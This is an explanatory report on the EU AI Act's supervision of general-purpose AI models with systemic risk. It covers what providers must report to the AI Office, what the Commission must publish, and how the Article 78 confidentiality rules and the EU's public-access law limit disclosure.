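# What the EU AI Office Publishes from Its Supervision of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk

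## The AI Office and the information it receives

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it requires the companies that develop the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks of those models, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. For example, a company might send the AI Office a risk assessment on whether its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, and some months later report that the same model had contributed to a long power cut. This report describes what citizens, researchers and rival companies can read of such information.

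Both documents are confidential when the AI Office receives them. Article 55 of the Act, which contains the duties on risk and incidents, applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to all information obtained under it. This expressly includes trade secrets, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, an online copy of the consolidated law. The public can therefore read this information only if it is released in another way, such as under a separate duty on the Commission to publish or by the company's own decision.

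### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have taken effect in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, lists four levels of risk for these systems, from minimal to unacceptable. A separate chapter of the Act covers the general-purpose models that many of these products run on.

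*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the current Act, contains the legal definitions. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can go into many different products. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a more concrete test, under which a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language.

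A provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company counts as a provider even if it offers the model for free or has no office in Europe. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market.

The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build with it. The European Commission's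 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, loss of human control over AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people and dangers to their fundamental rights.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the Commission's figure for identifying general-purpose models. The second is by a Commission decision that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of how much computation its training used.

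The 10^25 threshold is a proxy for high-impact capabilities, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises each time a stronger model appears, but the threshold stays the same unless it is amended. The Commission can change the threshold and is reviewing it. Any change would also alter how many companies must report to the AI Office.

### The Office, the Board and the scientific panel

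The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so the Office has no separate legal existence. Every mention of the Office in the Act is treated as a mention of the Commission. A fine or a formal demand for documents is therefore a Commission decision, and a report in the Office's files is a document held by the Commission.

Two other bodies influence the Office's supervision. The Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, before evaluating a model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, lists the secretariat of the Board among the Office's tasks. The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts and had only recently met for the first time when the Commission announced the start of enforcement on 3 August 2026. The panel's strongest tool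 is the qualified alert, a formal warning that can lead the Commission to class a model as a systemic-risk model or the Office to evaluate it.

The panel, whose experts the Commission appoints, can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider and to let panel members see the reply, but only as far as their task requires. Such requests are subject to due regard for trade secrets and confidential business information, according to *Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), Springlex's copy of the rules on the panel.

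The Office has few staff to read this information. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) described the unit for systemic-risk models as small and cited a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Parliament noted in its summary of the 2026 amendments that the Commission is to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical means.

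### What arrives, and who sends it

Some of the documents take their names from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary July 2025 code that providers may follow to show that they comply with the Act. A provider that has signed all or part of the Code is a signatory. Its Safety and Security Framework (Framework) sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models. Its Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) covers the risk assessment and safeguards for a single model.

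| Information | Legal basis | Who sends it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the condition for systemic risk | Article 52(1) | The provider | Without delay, at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will |
| Frameworks and Model Reports | Article 55(1) and the Code of Practice | Signatories | On the timetable in the Code |
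| Evidence of compliance by other means | Article 55(2) | Providers that follow neither the Code nor a harmonised standard | No fixed date in Article 55 |
| Incident reports | Article 55(1)(c) | Providers of systemic-risk models | Without undue delay |
| Replies to requests for information | Article 91 | Any provider of a general-purpose model | By the deadline in the request |
| Evaluation results | Article 92 | AI Office staff or experts whom the Commission appoints | After an evaluation |
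| Qualified alerts | Article 90 | The scientific panel | When the panel has grounds for one |
| Complaints about model providers | Article 89(2) | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | At any time |
| Complaints about AI systems under the Office's supervision | Article 85 | Any person or organisation | At any time |
| Whistleblower reports | Protection under the Whistleblower Directive | People with a professional link to a provider | At any time |

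The notification usually comes first. It can arrive before the model is finished, because the two-week deadline may start when it becomes known that the model will cross the threshold. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must include the information needed to show that the condition is met. It may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission finds those arguments not well enough supported, it rejects them and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model without a notification if it learns of the model itself. If it designates a model under the broader criteria in Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

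An incident report concerns harm that has already happened. The Act counts an event as a serious incident if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition refers to the malfunctioning of an AI system, but Article 55 requires the provider of the underlying model to report, so a provider may have to track events in products that other companies run. The Commission has issued a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason to avoid reporting.

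Article 55(1) expressly requires providers to report only incidents to the Office. It also requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the models against cyberattack, but it does not require them to routinely send the Office the resulting documents. The Office regularly receives risk assessments because of the Code.

The Commission must request any information beyond this. Under Article 91, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it may request the documentation that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. These requests are for assessing compliance, although the scientific panel can also prompt one for its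 own tasks. The article does not provide for a general survey of the industry.

The Office or its experts produce the evaluation results themselves. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated text, permits an evaluation when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may then demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software send queries to the model) or other technical means, including access to source code. The distinction between the provider's access and the Office's findings will matter in deciding whose secrets a published test result would reveal.

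### The legal status of the Code of Practice

No provider has to sign the Code. Under Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. It has more legal force than the Code because a provider that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The Code carries no such presumption.

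The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The amended Article 56 requires the Commission to assess whether codes of practice cover the duties in the Act, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and to publish its assessment. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether signatories comply with the code they signed.

A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under Article 55. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The provider can choose how to document these means, at least at first, and need not produce anything called a Framework or a Model Report. Christoph names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. He also reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories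 can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information that call for more detailed answers.

The Office's files are therefore uneven. For signatories, it should hold documents with a common structure that it can compare. For a non-signatory like Meta, it may hold more correspondence and less material that it can compare across companies, which would make it harder to describe the industry as a whole.

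### Complaints and whistleblowers

Some outsiders can also send the Office information. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's general form, the *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it covers only AI systems under the Office's supervision. It expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model providers. A citizen therefore cannot use it to tell the Office that they suspect a company has left a serious incident unreported.

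A second channel, for downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model), does cover those articles. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a complainant must explain why it qualifies, give reasons and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It must also identify itself. That is a lot to ask of a small firm whose product depends on the model, even though the Commission promises to treat the complaint confidentially.

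The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, launched at the end of November 2025, accepts anonymous reports only from people with a professional connection to a provider. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, explains that these include employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. They can report in any EU language, and the Office can send them further questions through a secure inbox without knowing their names. Legal protection against retaliation began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Employees who reported a breach of the Act during the tool's first eight months could therefore rely on secrecy but did not yet have the protection of the Whistleblower Directive.

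### Dates of application

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information and access, require corrective measures and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. For models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Act will apply from 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's (2025) answers to common questions. Until then, the Office may hold little information about older models that remain in use.

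The AI Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the duties in Article 55, the information powers in Articles 91 and 92, or the start of enforcement in August 2026. It also added to the Office's workload. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

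How much the new powers change in practice depends on how often the Commission uses them. Before they took effect, Christoph described an option that would have made their use routine, in which every signatory would receive a request for information asking it to show how it meets its commitments. The European Commission instead calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice in its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The Office had been holding these dialogues since 2025 and intends to continue or intensify them, with the formal powers used only where dialogue is not enough. It is therefore likely to get much of what it learns about the most capable models from meetings and follow-up questions, with no formal request or decision to record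 the exchange.

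## What the AI Act requires the Commission to publish

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish very little about the supervision of systemic-risk models. It must publish a list of the models and an assessment of whether the Code of Practice is adequate. It must also issue guidelines on parts of the Act and, by August 2029, publish a general evaluation of the law. No provision requires it to publish Model Reports, the number of serious incidents or a yearly account of systemic risks. The Commission may publish more, within Article 78's limits on disclosing confidential information.

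The AI Omnibus changed some of these rules in July 2026. According to its official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, it added a paragraph on the assessment of the Code, changed the rules on guidelines and created a duty to publish certain decisions about AI systems. It did not amend Article 52, which provides for the list of models, or Article 112, which provides for evaluation reports.

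### The list of systemic-risk models

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is public and to keep it up to date. The paragraph sets no deadline for the first version and does not specify what an entry must contain. But its chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, so by early December 2026 the Commission had been under this duty for sixteen months.

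When it publishes the list, the Commission must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The name of a model already on sale is not secret, but a provider may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model, so an immediate entry could disclose a product the company has not announced. An entry could also suggest to rivals that training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and some companies keep their training compute secret. It would not prove that the model passed this threshold, since the Commission can also designate models below it.

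These concerns could justify leaving a model off the list until its release, or publishing names without technical details, but they do not seem to justify having no list at all.

Even a bare list of names would show which providers have the duties in Article 55, so a company that builds products on one of the models could check whether its supplier is among them. Researchers could also count the models and providers under supervision. They would need that number to interpret any total of incidents, because ten incidents across five models would mean something different from ten across fifty.

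The list would not show how dangerous a model is. Most models on it would probably be there because of the amount of computation used to train them, which is only a proxy for what they can do. Article 52(6) does not require the Commission to state which risks it associates with a model, what tests found, what safeguards the provider uses or whether any incidents have occurred. The Commission also does not have to say whether a model is listed because it crossed the threshold or because the Commission decided to add it.

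A model's absence from the list would be harder to interpret. If the Commission accepts a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, the model stays off the list. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the argument or its reasons for accepting it. If a well-known model were missing, readers could not tell whether the Commission had exempted it, had withheld its name as a trade secret, had never received a notification or was late in updating the list.

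### Whether the list has appeared

The Commission does not appear to have published the list. As of early December 2026, neither a Commission page containing the list nor a Commission statement explaining its absence had been found. In late October, the Commission's online guide to Article 52 linked to guidelines on the scope of providers' duties but not to a list. A list could still exist, although the guide would be an obvious place to link to it.

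The Commission has also been reluctant to discuss which models are on the EU market. At a press briefing on 11 September 2026, a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the German technology news site heise, reports that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. An Article 52(6) list would not fully answer that question, because it need not distinguish between versions or show where a model is on sale, but it would have given the Commission a public source to refer to.

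Several reasons could explain a delay, though the Commission has not confirmed any of them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may lack information about some of these models. It may still be considering providers' arguments that their models should be exempt. New versions also appear often, and the Commission has to decide when one counts as a new model. These difficulties might explain an incomplete list, but the Commission's duty under Article 52(6) does not depend on resolving them.

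The European Commission can publish lists that it is not required to publish. Around the start of enforcement in August 2026, it released the names of more than 180 organisations that had signed a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. Article 50(7), which governs that code, does not require a public list. But those organisations had volunteered to sign a public code, whereas a systemic-risk classification is a legal status that a company may want to dispute.

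### The assessment of the Code of Practice

Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess whether the Code covers the duties in Article 53, which apply to providers of general-purpose models, and those in Article 55, which apply to providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission and the Board must also regularly monitor whether signatories achieve the Code's objectives and whether this helps the Act to work properly. The same paragraph requires the Commission to publish its "assessment of the adequacy" of the Code.

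The Commission has published one such assessment. CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* dates it to 1 August 2025 and describes it as an official opinion confirming that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* adds that the Code contains twelve commitments in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The commitments include documenting models, reporting serious incidents and protecting against cyberattack.

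The opinion appeared only weeks after the Code and one day before the providers' duties began to apply. The Commission could therefore judge the commitments in the Code, but not whether signatories would keep them.

The Omnibus changed who is responsible for later assessments of the Code. Article 56 previously required the AI Office and the Board to assess the Code together and publish the result. The Commission now makes and publishes the assessment itself after considering the Board's opinion, which Article 56(6) does not require it to publish. If the member states' representatives on the Board thought the Code was failing, the public might see only the Commission's response.

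The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure that would have given the Code general validity across the EU. Lawmakers considered formal approval unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect, according to recital 41 as reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The recital also states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The published assessment is therefore now the only document in which the Commission formally accepts the Code.

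The current *Article 56* allows the Commission to impose common rules on providers through an implementing act if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate. The Omnibus left this power in place. Signatories therefore have an interest in the outcome of any second assessment, but the Act does not set a date for one.

### Guidelines

Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The topics it lists mostly concern AI systems: the requirements for high-risk systems, the banned practices, the duties to label AI-generated content and the definition of an AI system. The list does not include the supervision of systemic-risk models, but it is not exhaustive, so the Commission can also issue guidelines on general-purpose models and has done so.

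The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the overlap between the AI Act and EU product-safety laws by 1 August 2027. It extended the guidelines on high-risk systems to cover the duties of organisations that use those systems. When the Commission issues guidelines, it must now involve the Board and give particular attention to small companies, slightly larger "small mid-caps", local public authorities and the sectors most affected.

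Guidelines explain the law, and Article 96 does not require the Commission to include anything it has learned from providers. It could still draw on that knowledge. For example, if several providers had misunderstood what counts as a serious incident, the Commission could clarify the definition without naming them. Readers would learn the correct interpretation but might not find out that the mistake had been common.

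### Evaluation reports to Parliament and the Council

The Act also requires the Commission to review how the law is working. There were 18 evaluation tasks between 2025 and 2031, according to a count on artificialintelligenceact.eu made before the Omnibus. The main ones are in *Article 112*, which is available in the European Commission's online guide.

| Paragraph of Article 112 | Subject | First due | Repeated | Express duty to publish |
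|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Within a year of the Act's entry into force | Every year while the Commission holds its delegated powers | No |
| 2 | Possible changes to the high-risk areas, the transparency duties and the system of supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | No |
| 3 | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency | 2 August 2029 | Every four years | Yes |
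| 5 | The functioning, powers and resources of the AI Office | 2 August 2028 | No | No |
| 6 | Progress on standards for developing general-purpose models energy-efficiently | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Yes |
| 7 | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk | 2 August 2028 | Every three years | No |
| 13 | Enforcement of the Act in its first years | 2 August 2031 | No | No |

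Paragraph 3 ends with the sentence "The reports shall be made public", and paragraph 6 contains a similar one. No other paragraph has such wording. The Act would therefore not require the Commission to publish its report on the AI Office, which would probably reveal the most about the supervision of models. This may matter little in practice, since the Commission normally publishes its formal reports to Parliament and the Council.

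To judge whether the Office has enough power and staff, the Commission would have to examine what the Office has done. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. The 2028 report could state how many requests followed, how long providers took to answer and how often the answers were incomplete. It could also give the number of incident reports and evaluations, or describe cases in which the Office lacked the staff or expertise to check a provider's claims.

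Article 112(5) does not require the Commission to name a provider, describe a model or say whether systemic risks have grown. The Commission could meet its duty with a general conclusion that the Office works well but needs more money.

The broader reviews have similar gaps. The reports under paragraph 2 must give particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the fines that member states impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. The required material on fines does not include those on providers of general-purpose models, because the Commission imposes them. The 2029 evaluation must consider the structure of enforcement and might recommend a separate EU agency, but Article 112 does not require it to break down the evidence by company or risk.

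Only paragraph 6 requires a report specifically about general-purpose models. The report must cover progress on energy-efficiency standards, but does not have to include any particular model's energy use. The "codes of conduct" in paragraph 7 are voluntary codes for AI systems that are not high-risk, and are separate from the Code of Practice.

Another report could explain changes to the list of systemic-risk models. Article 97 gives the Commission the power, for five years from 1 August 2024, to amend the computation threshold and the criteria for designating models. The Commission must draw up a report on its use of this and other delegated powers at least nine months before that period ends, by about the start of November 2028. Article 97 does not require the Commission to publish the report, but any amendment to the threshold would be public because it would change the law.

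### Model Reports, incident counts and a yearly account of risks

None of these provisions requires the Commission to publish Model Reports, which the Code introduced. Article 55 requires providers to send incident reports to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities, but does not require anyone to publish the reports or a count of them. Article 112 does not mention incidents.

The Act also does not require a yearly account of systemic risks. The annual review under Article 112(1) covers only the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses of AI systems. Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop a method for evaluating risk levels, but this is for deciding whether to add systems to those two lists or to the transparency rules.

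The Omnibus gives some further support to the view that no such duty exists. Lawmakers added a requirement to publish certain decisions about AI systems, including the names of the companies and any penalties. They also required the Commission to publish practical examples of how to improve people's understanding of AI. They added no similar requirement for the information that the Office receives about models. This omission is weak evidence that they opposed publication, because the Omnibus was a set of targeted amendments meant to simplify the Act. However, the new requirements do show that the Act uses explicit language when it requires the Commission to publish something.

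The best argument for a wider duty relies on Article 56. Under paragraph 5, the AI Office must aim to ensure that signatories report regularly on what they have done under the Code and on the results, measured against key performance indicators where appropriate. Paragraph 6 requires the Commission and the Board to monitor and evaluate the results. If the published assessment of adequacy must reflect this monitoring, the Commission would have to tell the public from time to time how well the Code is working.

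This interpretation has some support in the text. The power to impose common rules depends on a finding that the Code is "not adequate" after the assessment under paragraph 6, and that paragraph covers the Code's results as well as its contents. It would also be odd to call a code adequate if signatories routinely ignored it. Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act in closed talks between the EU institutions, so there is no public record that might show what they meant by adequacy.

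The wording of paragraph 6 nevertheless favours a narrower duty. It uses "assess" for whether the Code covers the legal duties, and "monitor and evaluate" for whether the Code achieves its objectives. The duty to publish applies to the "assessment". The opinion of August 2025 fits this interpretation, since the Commission issued it before there were any results to monitor. Paragraph 6 also sets no interval for publication and requires no figures.

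The Commission could still choose to publish its monitoring results. It already publishes other material about the Code, such as *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This study uses legal analysis and practices from other safety-critical industries to interpret the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It is meant to advise providers, whereas a monitoring report would inform the public about providers' conduct. For example, the Commission could publish the number of signatories that had assigned these responsibilities clearly, without naming the companies that had not.

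Even a regular report of this kind would be about the Code. It could show that every signatory had delivered its Model Reports on time without disclosing their findings. It would also leave out providers that have not signed, such as Meta, unless the Commission added information from its other supervision. Article 56(6) could therefore be a legal basis for regular reports on signatories' conduct, but a full account of systemic risks would need a wider range of evidence.

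## Confidentiality duties and public access to documents

The Commission may publish more about systemic-risk models than the AI Act requires, but Article 78 limits what it can disclose. If it does not publish a document, any EU citizen or resident can request it under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, and the Commission must then release it or justify a refusal. Neither law makes everything in the AI Office's files secret, but in practice the Commission treats files of this kind as closed to the public. It kept to that position in a long dispute over a similar document, the risk assessment of the social media platform X, even after the European Ombudsman found that it had acted wrongly.

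### The five paragraphs of Article 78

Article 78(1) of the Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, the national authorities that supervise products, the notified bodies that certify high-risk AI systems, and anyone else involved in applying the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). The last group would include scientific panel members and outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. A provider can still publish its own documents.

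Everyone in these groups must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in their work, so as to protect certain interests "in particular". activeMind.legal's *Article 78* and the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the article, list these interests:

- (a) intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
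- (b) the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- (c) public and national security
- (d) criminal and administrative proceedings
- (e) classified information

This list can be read as limiting the general duty, so that the Office may publish information if doing so would harm none of these interests or anything similar. It can also be read as merely explaining why everything the Office obtains is confidential. The first reading fits the wording better, since the duty is to respect confidentiality "in such a manner as to protect" the interests.

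*Baumeister* (2018), a ruling on financial supervision, also supports the narrow reading. An investor who had lost money in a fraud asked the German financial regulator for its file on the firm. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that information in such a file is confidential only if it is not already public and its release would probably harm the firm, third parties or the system of supervision. The Court was interpreting a different law, so the AI Office could still argue for the broad reading.

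Trade secrets will probably cause the most disputes. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been kept secret through reasonable steps by its holder. Training methods and safeguard details could easily qualify. An embarrassing test result is a harder case, because the company may want to hide it mainly to avoid bad publicity. Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and exposing wrongdoing in the public interest, but this exception is more useful to whistleblowers than to the Commission.

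Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only the data they strictly need. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion could make later publication harder. For example, to compare incidents over ten years, the Office would have to extract the figures before deleting the original reports.

Paragraph 3 mainly concerns AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. If disclosure would endanger security, the Commission must consult the national authority that supplied the information and the authority that uses the system before releasing the information. This rule would rarely affect documents about a model, but it could matter if a serious incident occurred in a police system built on one.

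In the online text of *Article 78*, paragraph 4 preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, as well as duties to provide information under national criminal law. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed on adequate confidentiality, so a foreign regulator could read a Model Report that is unavailable to European citizens.

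*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a similar gradation in the rules for general-purpose models, where more sensitive information goes to a smaller audience. Authorities receive confidential documentation, companies that build on a model receive the information they need to do so, and the public receives a summary of the training content.

### Provider documents and professional secrecy

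Article 53(7) expressly applies Article 78 to the documentation that all providers of general-purpose models must keep, and Article 55(3) does the same for information about systemic risks and incidents. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) repeats the rule for its documentation form and requires recipients to protect the contents against cyberattack. Article 78 also covers replies to requests for information and evaluation results, even without an express provision, because the Office obtains them in carrying out its tasks.

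Officials also have a personal duty under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union not to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, especially information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. In *Bank Austria* (2006), the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that this duty covers information only if few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at risk objectively deserves protection. The court also held that a company fined for joining a cartel had no such interest in hiding the details of its conduct. A provider that had broken the AI Act might have a similarly weak claim to secrecy about the breach.

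The Commission can be liable for damages if it fails to protect confidential information. In the 1970s, Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of his employer's breaches of competition law. The Commission later gave Hoffmann-La Roche documents that allowed it to identify him, and Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses.

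The duty of secrecy does not override the public's right of access. The Commission's rules of procedure, set out in a decision adopted in December 2024 (European Commission, 2024), require staff to keep information confidential "without prejudice to" Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission could therefore lawfully release a Model Report in response to a request if no exception applied, even though an official who leaked the same report would break the rules.

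### Four possible disclosures

Four examples show how far the limits in Article 78 extend. The assessments in the table are interpretations, because no court appears to have ruled on how the article applies to models.

| Possible disclosure | Interests most at stake under Article 78(1) | Could the Commission publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| A full Model Report | Trade secrets (a), security (c) and any open investigation (b) | No, unless the provider consents |
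| One named provider's test score | Trade secrets (a), investigations (b), security (c) and proceedings (d) | Arguable |
| A count of serious incidents | Usually none | Yes |
| A warning about a flaw in several models | Security (c) for technical details, trade secrets (a) for identifying ones | Yes, in general terms |

A full Model Report would almost certainly contain trade secrets, because it describes how the provider developed the model and what safeguards protect it. Publication could also endanger the public if the report explained how testers had obtained instructions for a biological weapon. But these objections apply to particular passages, not necessarily to the whole report, so the Commission could argue for publishing a version with those passages removed.

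The strength of a provider's claim that a test score is confidential depends partly on who ran the test. If the score comes from the provider's own unpublished report, the provider can argue that it shared the result in confidence and that competitors could learn from it. If the AI Office ran the test, the provider supplied access to the model but never held the result, so it would be harder to call the score the provider's trade secret. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 still applies, because the Office obtained the score in its work. Publication could also prejudice an open case, as readers might take a poor score as proof of a breach before the provider had a chance to respond. The Commission could best justify publishing a score after hearing the provider, if the score revealed nothing about how to misuse the model.

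A statement that the Office had received twelve incident reports in a year would not reveal a trade secret or identify a company. The Commission could therefore publish such a total unless it was so small that readers could guess which provider was involved. The Commission might delay publishing a breakdown by type of incident if the breakdown would reveal a confidential investigation.

Paragraph 4 supports the warning, but it only preserves powers that exist elsewhere. The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not expressly empower the Commission to warn the public, so it would have to rely on its general ability to communicate about its work. The warning would also need to be accurate and proportionate. For example, the Commission could tell companies that a common type of safeguard fails when users write in certain languages, without naming the models or publishing prompts that attackers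 could copy.

### How a request works

Under the rules of procedure, a researcher who wants the Model Report on a particular model can apply through the Commission's online portal, by email or by post. She must give her name, country and address, but not a reason. The request would go to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department that contains the AI Office. The department has fifteen working days to reply and can take another fifteen if the request is complex.

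A requester can ask only for documents that already exist. The Commission refuses requests that would require it to compile information from several documents or put substantial effort into extracting it. For example, a requester could ask for an internal briefing that contained the total number of incident reports. But if the Office had never added up the reports, it would not have to do so in response to a request, even though Article 78 would allow it to publish the total.

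Some exchanges may also leave no document to request. Commission staff need not register informal preliminary exchanges among themselves, and the system automatically deletes unregistered emails after six months. Public access to information about the Office's technical compliance dialogues with providers therefore depends heavily on how carefully the Office records them. The Commission publishes minutes of its managers' meetings with interest representatives, but a supervisory meeting with a provider may not count as such a meeting.

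The provider wrote the report, so the Commission must normally ask the provider whether it objects to release. The provider must have at least five working days to reply. The Commission can skip this step if it is clear that it must refuse access, that release would harm no protected interest, or that the document is already public. The provider has no veto, and if it does not reply, the Commission must decide without its input. If the Commission wants to release the report despite an objection, it must wait ten working days after notifying the provider, which can use that time to ask the General Court to block the release.

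Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 lists the permitted reasons for refusing access to documents. Under Article 4(1), the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, defence, international relations, economic policy or personal privacy. It does not weigh these interests against the benefits of disclosure. Article 4(2) protects commercial interests, court proceedings, legal advice, and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. Article 4(3) protects the Commission's decision-making. An overriding public interest in disclosure can defeat the exceptions in Article 4(2) and (3). Many of the interests protected by Article 78 of the AI Act overlap with those in Article 4, but Article 78 is not an additional exception.

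The researcher would have to show an overriding public interest in disclosing this particular report. A general appeal to transparency is not enough, as the EU General Court confirmed in *Batchelor v Commission* (*Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)*, 2026). A lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had asked for internal documents on the Commission's decision to make ByteDance subject to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large digital platforms. The court accepted that transparency was a public interest but found the lawyer's arguments too general. It added that transparency carries less weight in administrative matters than in lawmaking.

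If an exception covers only some passages, Article 4(6) requires the Commission to release the rest. In *Batchelor*, the court accepted that the exception for court proceedings covered all fifteen documents in full, so the Commission did not have to release any part of them. ByteDance was challenging the decision in court at the time, and the documents contained the Commission's internal views on the disputed points. If a provider sued the Commission over a decision under the AI Act, the Commission could withhold related internal notes that it might otherwise have had to release.

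A researcher who is refused a document has fifteen working days to ask the Commission to reconsider, through a confirmatory application. The Commission's Secretary-General decides, with the agreement of its Legal Service. The researcher cannot add documents at this stage, and the review excludes anything the Commission received after registering the first request. If the Commission refuses again, the researcher can complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. A complaint is free and the Ombudsman can inspect the document, but the Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. The court can annul the refusal, but the losing side may have to pay the other's costs, as happened to the applicant in *Batchelor*.

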